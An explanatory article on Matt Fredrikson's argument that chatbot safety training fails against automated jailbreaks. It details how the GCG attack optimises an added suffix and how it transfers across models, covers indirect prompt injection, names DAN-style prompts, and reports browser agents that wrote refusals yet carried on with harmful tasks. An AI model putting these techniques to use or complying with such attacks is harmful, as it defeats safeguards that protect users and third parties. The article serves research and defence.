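# Matt Fredrikson's argument that safety training does not hold up against automated attacks

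## The 2023 attack and what Fredrikson concluded from it

Companies train their AI chatbots to decline certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this training does not hold up when someone uses a computer to search for wording that gets past it. In July 2023 he and five co-authors published a method for doing this and showed that the wording it found worked on leading commercial chatbots of the time. Fredrikson is now also chief executive of Gray Swan, an AI security company he co-founded with Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon colleague and co-author of the 2023 paper. He said in a June 2026 interview for Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* that the company grew out of more than a decade of their research on weaknesses in deep learning systems.

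### Refusal training and hand-made jailbreaks

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. At that point the model would give users "plausible internet content", much of it inappropriate, as Fredrikson put it in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* Developers therefore train the model further on examples of the conversations they want. In refusal training, some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the model learns from them to decline harmful requests, including many that are not in the examples.

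Safety training works well on the requests people normally type, as Kolter (2023) said in a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. But he complained that it doesn't erase anything from the model. The knowledge of how to build a bomb is still there, and developers have only "plastered over it".

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users wrote jailbreaks by hand. Some told the chatbot that it was in "developer mode"; others asked it to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now". OpenAI added such prompts to its training data to teach the model to resist them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), a new jailbreak followed each fix.

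Hand-made jailbreaks were a nuisance but looked manageable, because somebody had to think up each one, and once it circulated the company could train against it. Fredrikson, Zou, Wang and their colleagues acknowledged on the web page accompanying their paper that these jailbreaks take a lot of effort to design and that companies can often patch them easily.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), published the same month, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is that a model's goals compete. Its training rewards it for following instructions and also for refusing some of them, and a clever prompt can set the first goal against the second. The second reason, called mismatched generalisation, is that a model can understand many kinds of input that never came up in its safety training, so it can respond to harmful requests in forms it hasn't learned to refuse.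 People who write jailbreaks by hand use whichever of these forms they happen to find, while a computer can search for them methodically.

### How the search works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG adds a string of text to the end of a harmful request, and its search changes only that string.

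GCG searches for text that makes the model open its reply with an agreeable phrase that also repeats the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to do that". A model that has begun this way tends to supply the rest. One particular harmful answer would make a poor target, because a model can word an answer in countless ways and a string tuned to that answer would be no use for other requests. The phrase repeats the request because, if the target were only the word "Sure", the search could succeed by finding text that makes the model ignore the request and tell a joke.

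A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The attacker can therefore calculate how likely the model is to open with the target phrase, and the search minimises this quantity, the loss:

L = −log p(target opening | request + added text)

Here p is the probability of the opening given everything that comes before it, and the logarithm is the natural one. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. In an invented example, the opening has six tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The opening then has a probability of 0.000001 and the loss is about 13.8, so the model will almost never begin that way. If some added text raises the probability of each token to about 0.89, the probability of the opening rises to about 0.5 and the loss falls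 to about 0.69. The model then begins with the agreeable phrase about half the time.

Finding such text is the hard part. Someone attacking an image model can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether that helps, but words can't be adjusted slightly, and there are far too many possible strings to try them all. GCG guides its search with the gradient, the slope of the loss, which the attacker can compute for an open model, one whose internal numbers anybody can download. For every position in the string and every token that might go there, the gradient estimates how much the swap would raise or lower the loss.

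These estimates are rough, because a slope describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a word is a large one. GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It tries a sample of the shortlisted swaps on the model, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and starts again from the new string. Kolter called this about the simplest thing one could do with a gradient. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was nearly the same, but it chose one position in the string before looking for a replacement. GCG compares replacements at every position, and this small difference mattered a good deal.

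A string tuned to one request on one model may depend on quirks of both. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for a string that lowered the combined loss over 25 requests, and in some runs over several models as well. They added new requests as the string began to work on the earlier ones. A string that lowers the loss on all of them has to exploit something they have in common, so it also tends to work on requests, and sometimes on models, that were not used in the search.

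Later research suggests why the opening words matter so much. Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* explains that safety training teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with something like an apology, and that those first few tokens set the tone for the rest of the reply. The researchers call the problem "shallow safety alignment". If they are right, an attack that controls the first few words of a reply has already bypassed most of the safety training.

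### What the attack achieved

The test requests included cybercrime, threats and misinformation. The attack success rate is the share of requests on which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour, and Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. A wrong recipe for an explosive would count as much as a right one, so the figures measure how often refusal failed but are a poor guide to how much harm the answers could do.

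The first targets were two small open models: Vicuna-7B, which its makers had trained on ChatGPT's responses, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. With a separate string for each of 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 99% of them with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. The researchers then tuned one universal string per model on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Oddly, the universal string did better on Llama 2 than strings tuned to each request, but its success on new requests shows that the attack's successes were not just flukes tied to individual requests.

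With the same target and the same 25 requests as GCG, AutoPrompt succeeded on 35% of the held-out requests with Llama 2 and did exactly as well as GCG with Vicuna. Gray Swan's website later described the method that Zou, Wang and colleagues presented in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method" for large language models, which seems a little generous given AutoPrompt's results. In 2023 they had credited earlier automatic methods with limited success, and claimed to be first only in showing that universal strings found by a computer could work reliably across many different models.

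News coverage focused on transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works on another. The team discovered it almost by accident. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* recounts that they had been attacking Meta's open chatbot when co-author Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. The attacker needs no access to the closed model's workings and only has to paste the string after the request.

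The full test used 388 requests and strings built on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another family of open models. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model attacked | Request alone | Request plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | One string built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
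| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

People usually quote the last column, which describes an attacker who gets several tries, since a request counts as a success if any of the strings worked. The scoring for PaLM 2 is more lenient still, because the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them complied. The figures are now historical, since all of these models are long out of date and the companies had the results before publication. They still show refusal training working in the first column and failing on most of the same models in the last.

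One author also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused despite the strings, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. Running the search for longer did not always help. As the loss fell, transfer improved at first and then got worse, apparently because the string had become too closely fitted to the models used to find it.

Nobody knows exactly why the attacks transfer between models. The high success rate against GPT-3.5 is probably partly because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers. That cannot explain the results for PaLM 2 or Claude 1, and Claude 2 resisted almost all the attacks for reasons the researchers could only guess at. In his talk, Kolter dismissed the idea that similar architectures were responsible and thought the most likely cause was that all these models learn from much the same text. Fredrikson has been cautious about why the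 strings work at all. He told Science News that a model may be responding to correlations in its training data, and that its behaviour is "surprising and inexplicable to us, because we're not aware of those correlations".

### What Fredrikson said about it

Fredrikson's fullest comments from July 2023 are in Carnegie Mellon's announcement, where he said "we simply don't have a convincing way to stop this from happening". He said the next step was to work out how to fix the models, and that learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence. He was describing the state of the art that summer and did not say that a fix was impossible. The joint web page goes further, raising the possibility that "the very nature of deep learning models makes such threats inevitable". The often-quoted line that there is "no obvious solution" is Kolter's, from the report by Metz (2023)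 in *The New York Times*.

He also said that the team had not set out to attack commercial chatbots, but the work showed that people can attack even a very large closed model by learning how to break smaller open ones. Keeping a model's internals private therefore protects it less than a company might expect, at least while someone else publishes a similar enough model.

Fredrikson said that getting a chatbot to produce offensive or dangerous text "may not be especially severe". He was more concerned that language models would come to run autonomous systems without human supervision, and that an attack of this kind could then hijack those systems. He also described a more immediate harm, telling Metz that people could use chatbots to persuade others to believe disinformation.

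Fredrikson gave his plainest summary in an interview with the Pittsburgh station KDKA, carried in CBS News' *Pittsburgh researchers warn guardrails on ChatGPT and other chatbots*. He said the developers had put guardrails on their models, and "we've shown that those guardrails aren't sufficient". According to the same report, he and Kolter expect that safeguards can improve as the systems develop. People often sum up his position by calling safety training "brittle", which is reasonable, but it was other people who used the word in that sense. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had no part in the work, spoke to Metz of the "brittleness" of the defences, and Kolter used the word of alignment techniques in December, while explaining why some people might be alarmed. The abstract of the 2023 paper uses it to describe hand-made jailbreaks, which are "brittle in practice".

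In May 2024, ten months after the paper, Fredrikson spoke at the RSA Conference, a large security meeting in San Francisco. BGR's *You can trick ChatGPT into breaking its own rules* (2024) relays his remarks from a report in PCMag. "Conversational AIs are bad at distinguishing instructions from data," he said. A chatbot takes in its user's request and any document it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a command that a stranger has planted in the document as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It connects the 2023 attack to his worry about autonomous systems, because an assistant that can read and send emails could carry out a command planted in a message it receives.

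Fredrikson still thought that breaking the chatbots of the day did limited harm. Maruccia, in *Complex adversarial attacks can force generative AI services to bypass security filters*, reports that Fredrikson expected more trouble as people put language models to new uses. He thought that building attacks would help defenders learn to detect them, but that using machine learning to prevent them was "deeply challenging".

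According to reports of the talk, optimising a string over dozens of requests could take up to 24 hours of computing. This seems slightly at odds with Kolter's remark to Metz that one could make as many attacks as one liked in a short time, but the team had found a shortcut by then. Maruccia reports that they fed their strings into their own language model, which produced new ones that worked on commercial chatbots. ChatGPT refused when BGR's writer tried the string from Fredrikson's demonstration, as one would expect if a company can block any string it has seen but new ones keep being produced.

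The claim is that training which works on ordinary requests may not work on inputs chosen by an optimiser. Zou and colleagues observed that most safety training prepares a model for what they called "natural" attacks, which people write by hand, and they suspected that automated attacks would defeat many existing methods. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an attacker may add ten of them to a request. There are about 10^45 possible additions. If only one in 10^27 got past the refusal training, a person typing at random would never find one, and testers who sampled prompts would report a perfect score. But about 10^18 working additions would remain, and a search that follows the slope of the loss could find one without sampling at random.

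## The comparison with a decade of attacks on image classifiers

Ten years before the chatbot attack, researchers found a similar weakness in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. They have tried to fix it ever since, with modest success, and much of the pessimism about chatbots comes from that record. Fredrikson has worked on both the attacks and the defences.

### How a small change fools a classifier

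A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each point. Call the list x. An attacker looks for a change d that makes the classifier as wrong as possible about x + d but is too small to matter to a person:

maximise L(x + d), subject to size(d) ≤ e

L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability, and e is the limit on the size of the change. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. Researchers usually set e so that no color value in the picture changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

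The search is easy. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for each pixel value, moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Training uses the same calculation, but adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to lower the loss. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," said Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2023 chatbot paper, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

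Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and found one that was hard to see for every picture they tried. They got one well-known classifier to label a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

Random noise did far less damage than optimised changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still labelled about half correctly. Optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. One proposed explanation is that a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and slight shifts in the harmful direction add up across all of them, whereas random shifts mostly cancel out. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore reveals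 little about how it will handle an optimised attack, and the same is true of testing a chatbot with random strings.

The adversarial examples also transferred between digit classifiers. Depending on the pair, 2% to 87% of the examples built on one classifier also fooled the other.

Fredrikson joined this research early, as a co-author of *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The paper describes an attack that calculates how each pixel affects each possible answer, then changes only the few pixels that do most to push the picture towards the label the attacker wants. It could make a classifier read any handwritten digit as any other 97% of the time, changing on average about 4% of the picture, or some 32 of its 784 pixels. Each example took less than a second to make. Papernot and colleagues warned that slightly altering a stop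 sign could cause a driverless car not to stop. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Fredrikson and other colleagues found further weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020.

Fredrikson stresses what the image attacks reveal about the models. He told Science News that a model that seems to agree with people "is going about that task very differently than humans".

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how differently classifiers and people see images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard classifier was at least 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat, though a person would still see noise. Over many repetitions, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one category vary in about 10 by the same measure. Images that the classifier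 confidently calls a cat therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures, so any picture an attacker might start from is close to one of them. Across 18 classifiers, the ones that resisted attack better had fewer of these directions, but even the best had far too many. The evidence is a correlation backed by a simplified mathematical model, so it doesn't settle the cause, but it fits Fredrikson's remark well.

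### What the defences achieved

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each training step, developers attack the current classifier and then train it on the altered pictures with the correct labels. The usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much compute, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

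Making classifiers more robust also makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust classifier correctly labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.3% of pictures under attack. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary pictures right, so the robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Some of the difference comes from comparing unlike designs. On average, the defended classifiers trail the best ordinary one by 12.0 percentage points, but they trail ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design by 7.6. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that no model had yet resisted these attacks while keeping top accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that is still true.

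Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 74% accuracy under attack in 2024, and the best figure has risen by only about one point since. They estimated that larger models and more data would raise accuracy to about 90% at most, and that reaching that level would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years. But part of the shortfall is a flaw in the test. People in their small study also scored only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted.

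Many published defences were also much weaker than they looked. Carlini showed his audience one from a leading security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right, and its makers' own attack raised its accuracy instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. He said his field understood this problem best, after some nine thousand papers, and researchers still couldn't get it right.

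Much of Fredrikson's own work on defence replaces testing with proof. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter a model's answer, however clever the attacker. In an invented example, a classifier scores "cat" 0.6 above its next choice, and this lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change to the picture. An attacker has to wipe out the whole lead, which takes a change of at least 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. No change smaller than 0.3 can flip the answer. In general:

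guaranteed radius = lead / K

K is an upper bound on how fast the lead can shrink, known as a Lipschitz bound. One can get a value for K by bounding each layer of the network and multiplying the results, but for ordinary networks the product is enormous. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) puts the bound for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at more than ten million, at which a lead of 0.6 guarantees practically nothing.

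To lower the bound through training, Leino and colleagues gave the network an extra output meaning "cannot certify", which it returns whenever the lead is too small for the guarantee. Since that output is never the correct label, training penalises it, and the network learns to keep its leads large and its bound low. The bound fell to about 16. The network got 77.0% of ordinary pictures right and could certify a correct answer for 58.4%. With ordinary training, the figures were 85.7% and 0%. When Leino and colleagues attacked the network, it still got 69.2% right, so its true robustness lay between 58.4% and 69.2%.

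A certificate is reliable only if K is calculated correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) builds on this approach but replaces the original method of computing the bound with a program that a computer can prove correct, on the grounds that the original method is not guaranteed to be sound.

Fredrikson has carried on with this work. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, designed a network in which a change to the picture cannot grow as it passes through the layers, which keeps the bound tight even in very large networks. These are the main CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

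| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | With the limited change | Limit on the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no defence | 94.8 | 0 under attack | 8/255 for each number | Salvatore and colleagues |
| Most robust in tests | 93.6 | 75.3 under attack | 8/255 for each number | Bunzel |
| LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 certified | 36/255 in total length | Hu and colleagues |
| LipNeXt | 92.7 | 55.8 certified | 108/255 in total length | Hu and colleagues |

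LipNeXt's 81.7% does not show an improvement over 75.3%, because the two figures limit the attacker's changes differently. LipNeXt's certificate covers changes with a total length of up to 36/255, where total length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 makes a change about twelve times as long. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ordinary pictures correctly and certifies 41.2%, while the best ordinary classifier gets 91.0% right.

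### The inference to language models

In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues wrote that the best defences in vision are "almost never used in practice", because they are computationally inefficient, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and usually work only against a narrowly defined kind of attack. If chatbots follow the same pattern, they argued, precedent favours "rigorous wholesale alternatives" over repairing a model after it has become capable of producing harmful content. Their criticism also applied to their own work, since the three defences they cited include the certified networks of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson and a method that Kolter had developed with two colleagues.

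The later figures support the objection about accuracy. The objection about computation is weaker, at least for Fredrikson's approach. His 2021 network took about an hour and a half to train, compared with under four minutes for an ordinary one, but the bound needs computing only once, and checking a new picture then takes almost no computation. Narrowness seems the most serious of the three objections. A certificate that covers tiny changes spread over a picture does not cover a sticker, and Science News describes a 2018 experiment in which Bo Li and colleagues placed stickers on a stop sign and a classifier misread it.

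Zou and five co-authors made this argument together, and on their project page they suggested that such threats might be inevitable. Kolter made the remark in *Fortune* about years passing without a good fix. Ten years of failure is weak evidence for inevitability, since the next idea might work. Deep learning is not obviously to blame either, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness.

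### How far the comparison holds

GCG and the attacks on image classifiers both use the gradient of a loss, and both produce inputs that also work on models the attacker has never examined. Chatbot defenders also face a problem that undid many vision defences, because surviving the attacks its makers tried is poor evidence that a defence will survive the next one.

Text is harder to search than images because words can't change gradually as pixels can. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker can move smoothly between those lists, but most of the points between them don't correspond to any word. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the fixed set of tokens also narrows the attacker's options, and Carlini thought it might make chatbots easier to defend. He said an image has about a million numbers that an attacker can adjust freely, while a prompt has perhaps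 a thousand words, each from a fixed list of about a hundred thousand tokens.

A defence can also look stronger than it is when attacks are hard to find. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and that he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observed that people were still finding more effective attacks than automated methods could. A chatbot that withstands GCG may therefore still be vulnerable to a patient person. This also complicates the lesson of 2023, because automated attacks had not replaced human ingenuity.

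A better reason for optimism is that a chatbot writes its reply token by token, whereas a classifier gives a single label. A defender can therefore step in at any point in the reply, even after an attack has determined the opening words. The failed attempts to protect classifiers are weak evidence of how well that would work. Vision researchers also made their problem very demanding, as Carlini admitted, by assuming that the attacker had complete access to the model. Companies can withhold that access, though this is less useful because attacks developed on one model can work on others.

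The limit e has no natural counterpart in text. Image researchers need it because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would change the right answer and prove nothing. A model that gives bomb-making instructions has failed whatever the user typed, so an attacker is free to add gibberish, invent characters or spread a request over several messages. Certification depends on the change being small and bounded, and these changes are not.

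As with images, guarantees are possible for text if they cover only limited changes to the input. Science News describes a method by Aounon Kumar of Harvard and colleagues that systematically deletes tokens from a prompt until only the original harmful request remains, which the chatbot can then refuse. It works if the attacker only added text and the prompt is fairly short. It is slow on long prompts and does not protect against rewording, two drawbacks it shares with the vision defences.

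Without a limit, nobody has to decide whether an altered input still deserves its old label, which the image benchmark gets wrong for about a tenth of its pictures. That might make failure easier to define, but Rando and colleagues would give this little weight. They argue that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that researchers often leave the judgement to another language model, which can make mistakes and which an attacker can also fool. Some harmful outputs don't reveal a weakness, as when a user supplies a harmful passage and asks a chatbot to repeat it. People can recognise a clear failure, but an optimiser can only work with a formula, so GCG aims for an agreeable opening as a stand-in. A defence that blocks that opening may leave other routes to the same answer.

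For these reasons, Rando and colleagues conclude that the language-model problem is harder than the image problem to define, solve and evaluate, and they warn that another decade of work may achieve little. Salvatore and colleagues also suspect that getting an AI to behave well across all possible text and images "may be even harder", although they measured only how networks classify images. The case that evaluation is harder seems strong. It is less clear that defence is harder, because the search space is smaller and a reply takes many steps. Carlini urged AI alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

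## Whether patching or more training can close the gap

When a company learns of a new jailbreak, it can block the text, filter out text that looks odd, add a warning to the model's instructions or train the model again. Fredrikson argues that AI developers still lack the kind of repair programmers are used to. In his June 2026 interview with Latent Space, he gave the example of a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it and overwrites neighbouring memory. Attackers can use this to take over the program. The well-known repair is to make the program check the length of the data, or to rewrite it in a language that does so automatically. He said of AI security that "we are not there yet".

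The length check stops every oversized input, including ones nobody has thought of, because the flaw is in a particular piece of code. Nobody can identify the piece of a language model that causes a jailbreak, so developers mostly work from examples of attacks and hope that the fix covers others. Fredrikson's "yet" leaves open the possibility of better repairs, which he treats as a matter for research. He thinks companies can already get real value from these systems with the best security available.

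### Blocking, filtering and prompting

Blocking a known attack string is easy and rarely affects honest users. In 2023, Zou and colleagues expected the examples they published to stop working soon, but they were unsure whether anyone could adequately address the underlying problem.

A blocklist fails because an attacker can evade it with small changes in wording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study on which Fredrikson is a senior author, describes a group of 63 nearly identically worded attacks on AI agents that together succeeded against nine models. A company that blocked the exact text of one attack would still have been open to the other 62.

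Filtering casts a wider net. The strings that GCG finds often look like gibberish, so a company can reject text that looks odd. The usual measure of oddness is perplexity, which a second language model computes from the probability it gives the text:

perplexity = exp(−log p(text) / n)

Here n is the number of tokens. In an invented example, the model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 1 in 30, and each token of a GCG string a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexities are then 30 and 5,000, so a filter with a limit of 500 would let the sentence through and block the string.

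A perplexity filter, which blocks text that reads like gibberish, works until the attacker knows about it and searches for text that passes. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Fredrikson, judged these filters effective only against attacks that don't adapt to them. Some of the 2023 attack strings already contained readable phrases that roughly described what the attacker wanted. People who write attacks by hand produce fluent text, which the filter doesn't catch.

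A filter can also screen for harmful content. Claude's chat website seemed to have one in 2023, and Zou and colleagues got past it in at least one case by adding a conversational step before the request. They were pessimistic about detectors in general because attackers in computer vision had learned to fool the detector and the classifier at the same time.

Fredrikson told Latent Space that companies often come to Gray Swan after they have released a product, run into trouble and failed to fix it themselves. Many have rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, or added constant reminders of the agent's original goal. He said this gets them "a little bit of the way there". The model has to carry out a difficult task while keeping track of a set of rules, and successful injections tend to create confusion about which rules apply.

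The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected fit this account. In one group, attackers used formal-looking documents to claim that the standard guidelines no longer applied. These attacks worked in eight scenarios and against five models. If the developer's rules and the attacker's are both text, adding more rules doesn't settle which ones the model will follow. Still, Fredrikson was speaking from experience with customers and gave no measurements, and his company sells an alternative to prompting.

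### Adversarial training

Zou and colleagues thought that adversarial training, already used on image classifiers, was perhaps the most natural response to their attack. They left open whether a language model trained this way would withstand a slightly different attack, such as a longer search, and whether it would keep its general abilities.

The computation needed to generate attacks during training is also a problem. The usual attack in adversarial training for image models takes ten steps. In the 2023 experiments, GCG ran for 500 steps and tried 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 trials for a single string. Developers who want new attacks throughout training therefore have a strong reason to cut the search short.

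One measured case is R2D2, a version of the small open model Mistral-7B that its makers trained against GCG. Zou, Phan and colleagues compared it with a refusal-trained Mistral-7B on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The attack success rates are in per cent:

| Attack | Refusal-trained Mistral-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (request alone) | 57.8 | 16.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 |
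| Multilingual | 34.1 | 4.7 |
| Manual | 77.4 | 14.2 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 |
| RepE attack | 73.7 | 30.7 |
| Input embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 |

Training against GCG cut GCG's success rate by more than nine-tenths. R2D2 also did better against every other attack, so some of the resistance carried over. But PAIR's success rate fell by only about a seventh and TAP-T's by a fifth. An attacker can choose the method, so the success rate of the most effective attack on each model matters more than the average, and that rate fell only from 95.0% to 68.7%.

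R2D2 was also a worse chatbot. It scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of the quality of a model's answers, while the refusal-trained model scored 7.60. On a set of general ability tests, R2D2 scored 61.2 and the refusal-trained model scored 65.4.

The two models differ in more than their exposure to GCG, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that exposure. R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of further training, which may explain part of its lower quality. The refusal-trained Mistral was also a weak starting point, since it complied with more than half of the harmful requests without any attack. The paper also presents a rival defence to R2D2, although Zou, Phan and their co-author Dan Hendrycks had also worked on HarmBench, the project that produced R2D2.

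The same tests included Llama-3-8B, which had undergone refusal training. PAIR succeeded against it only 18.7% of the time and TAP-T 17.4%, much less often than against R2D2, but GCG succeeded 44.5% of the time and prefilling 84.9%. The comparison with R2D2 is rough because the underlying models differ. Another question in the 2023 paper was whether more ordinary safety training would solve part of the problem. These results suggest that it probably would, but that it would do little to stop some attacks.

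Zou and colleagues also cited a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that any training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it will leave the model open to adversarial prompts. R2D2 is consistent with this conjecture, but one small model isn't enough to establish it.

### When a chatbot becomes an agent

Refusal training can fail without an attack if the model is put to a new use. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024), which Fredrikson co-authored, tested models that operate a web browser. The researchers wrote 100 harmful tasks, each in a chat version and a browser version. In one pair, the chat version asks for an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. The researchers also built 40 imitation websites so that the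 agents could do no real damage on most of the tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Agents built on eight models attempted 10% to 74% of the tasks when simply asked. The researchers then tried attacks on the tasks each agent had refused. Adding one ready-made GCG string raised the totals by 3 to 18 percentage points, while having people reword the requests raised them by 24 to 63 points, to 98% for GPT-4o. The automated attack did poorly, but the string came from smaller models, and a fresh search might have done better.

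Longer input doesn't seem to be the explanation, because putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests made only Google's Gemini noticeably more compliant. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training mostly covers short conversations and includes few browser tasks. Sometimes an agent wrote "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" several times but carried on with the task. The researchers thought training might have rewarded the wording of a refusal, whether or not the model then stopped.

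This gap looks easier to close than the one GCG exposed, because developers can add browser tasks to the training data. But Kumar and colleagues doubted that anyone could foresee every use of an agent before release. Their figures are for models from 2024 and are weak evidence about today's models.

### Whether newer models are harder to break

Some evidence against Fredrikson's argument comes from the 2023 paper itself. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that their attack worked less often on newer models, which "speaks somewhat against" the prediction that attacks will always succeed. But they warned that the trend might be misleading, because attacks transfer especially well between a model and its imitator. Vicuna was in effect an imitator of GPT-3.5, which may therefore have looked unusually weak and made later models look strong by comparison.

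They proposed training similar imitators of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks built on those worked better. In their own tests, strings built on Llama models that had learned from Claude's output transferred better than the others, but that result is an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to break.

By 2026 Kolter conceded that models were getting better at resisting jailbreaks. He told Latent Space that the improvement comes from training them explicitly to do so, and that making a model bigger does not by itself make it more robust.

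Gray Swan's public competition in late 2025 gives some support to Kolter's view. Contestants tried indirect prompt injection on AI agents through material such as emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's co-authors include staff of several companies whose models were tested, as well as researchers from the British and American government AI institutes.

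The researchers compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to see whether more capable models resisted attacks better. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against more capable models. But if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Thirteen models are too few to show whether a relationship exists, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.74 to +0.29 for the correlation.

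Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Within the Claude family, though, the larger models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier competition, in which 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models produced more than 60,000 violations. Robustness was only weakly related to capability, size or the computing power a model used when answering.

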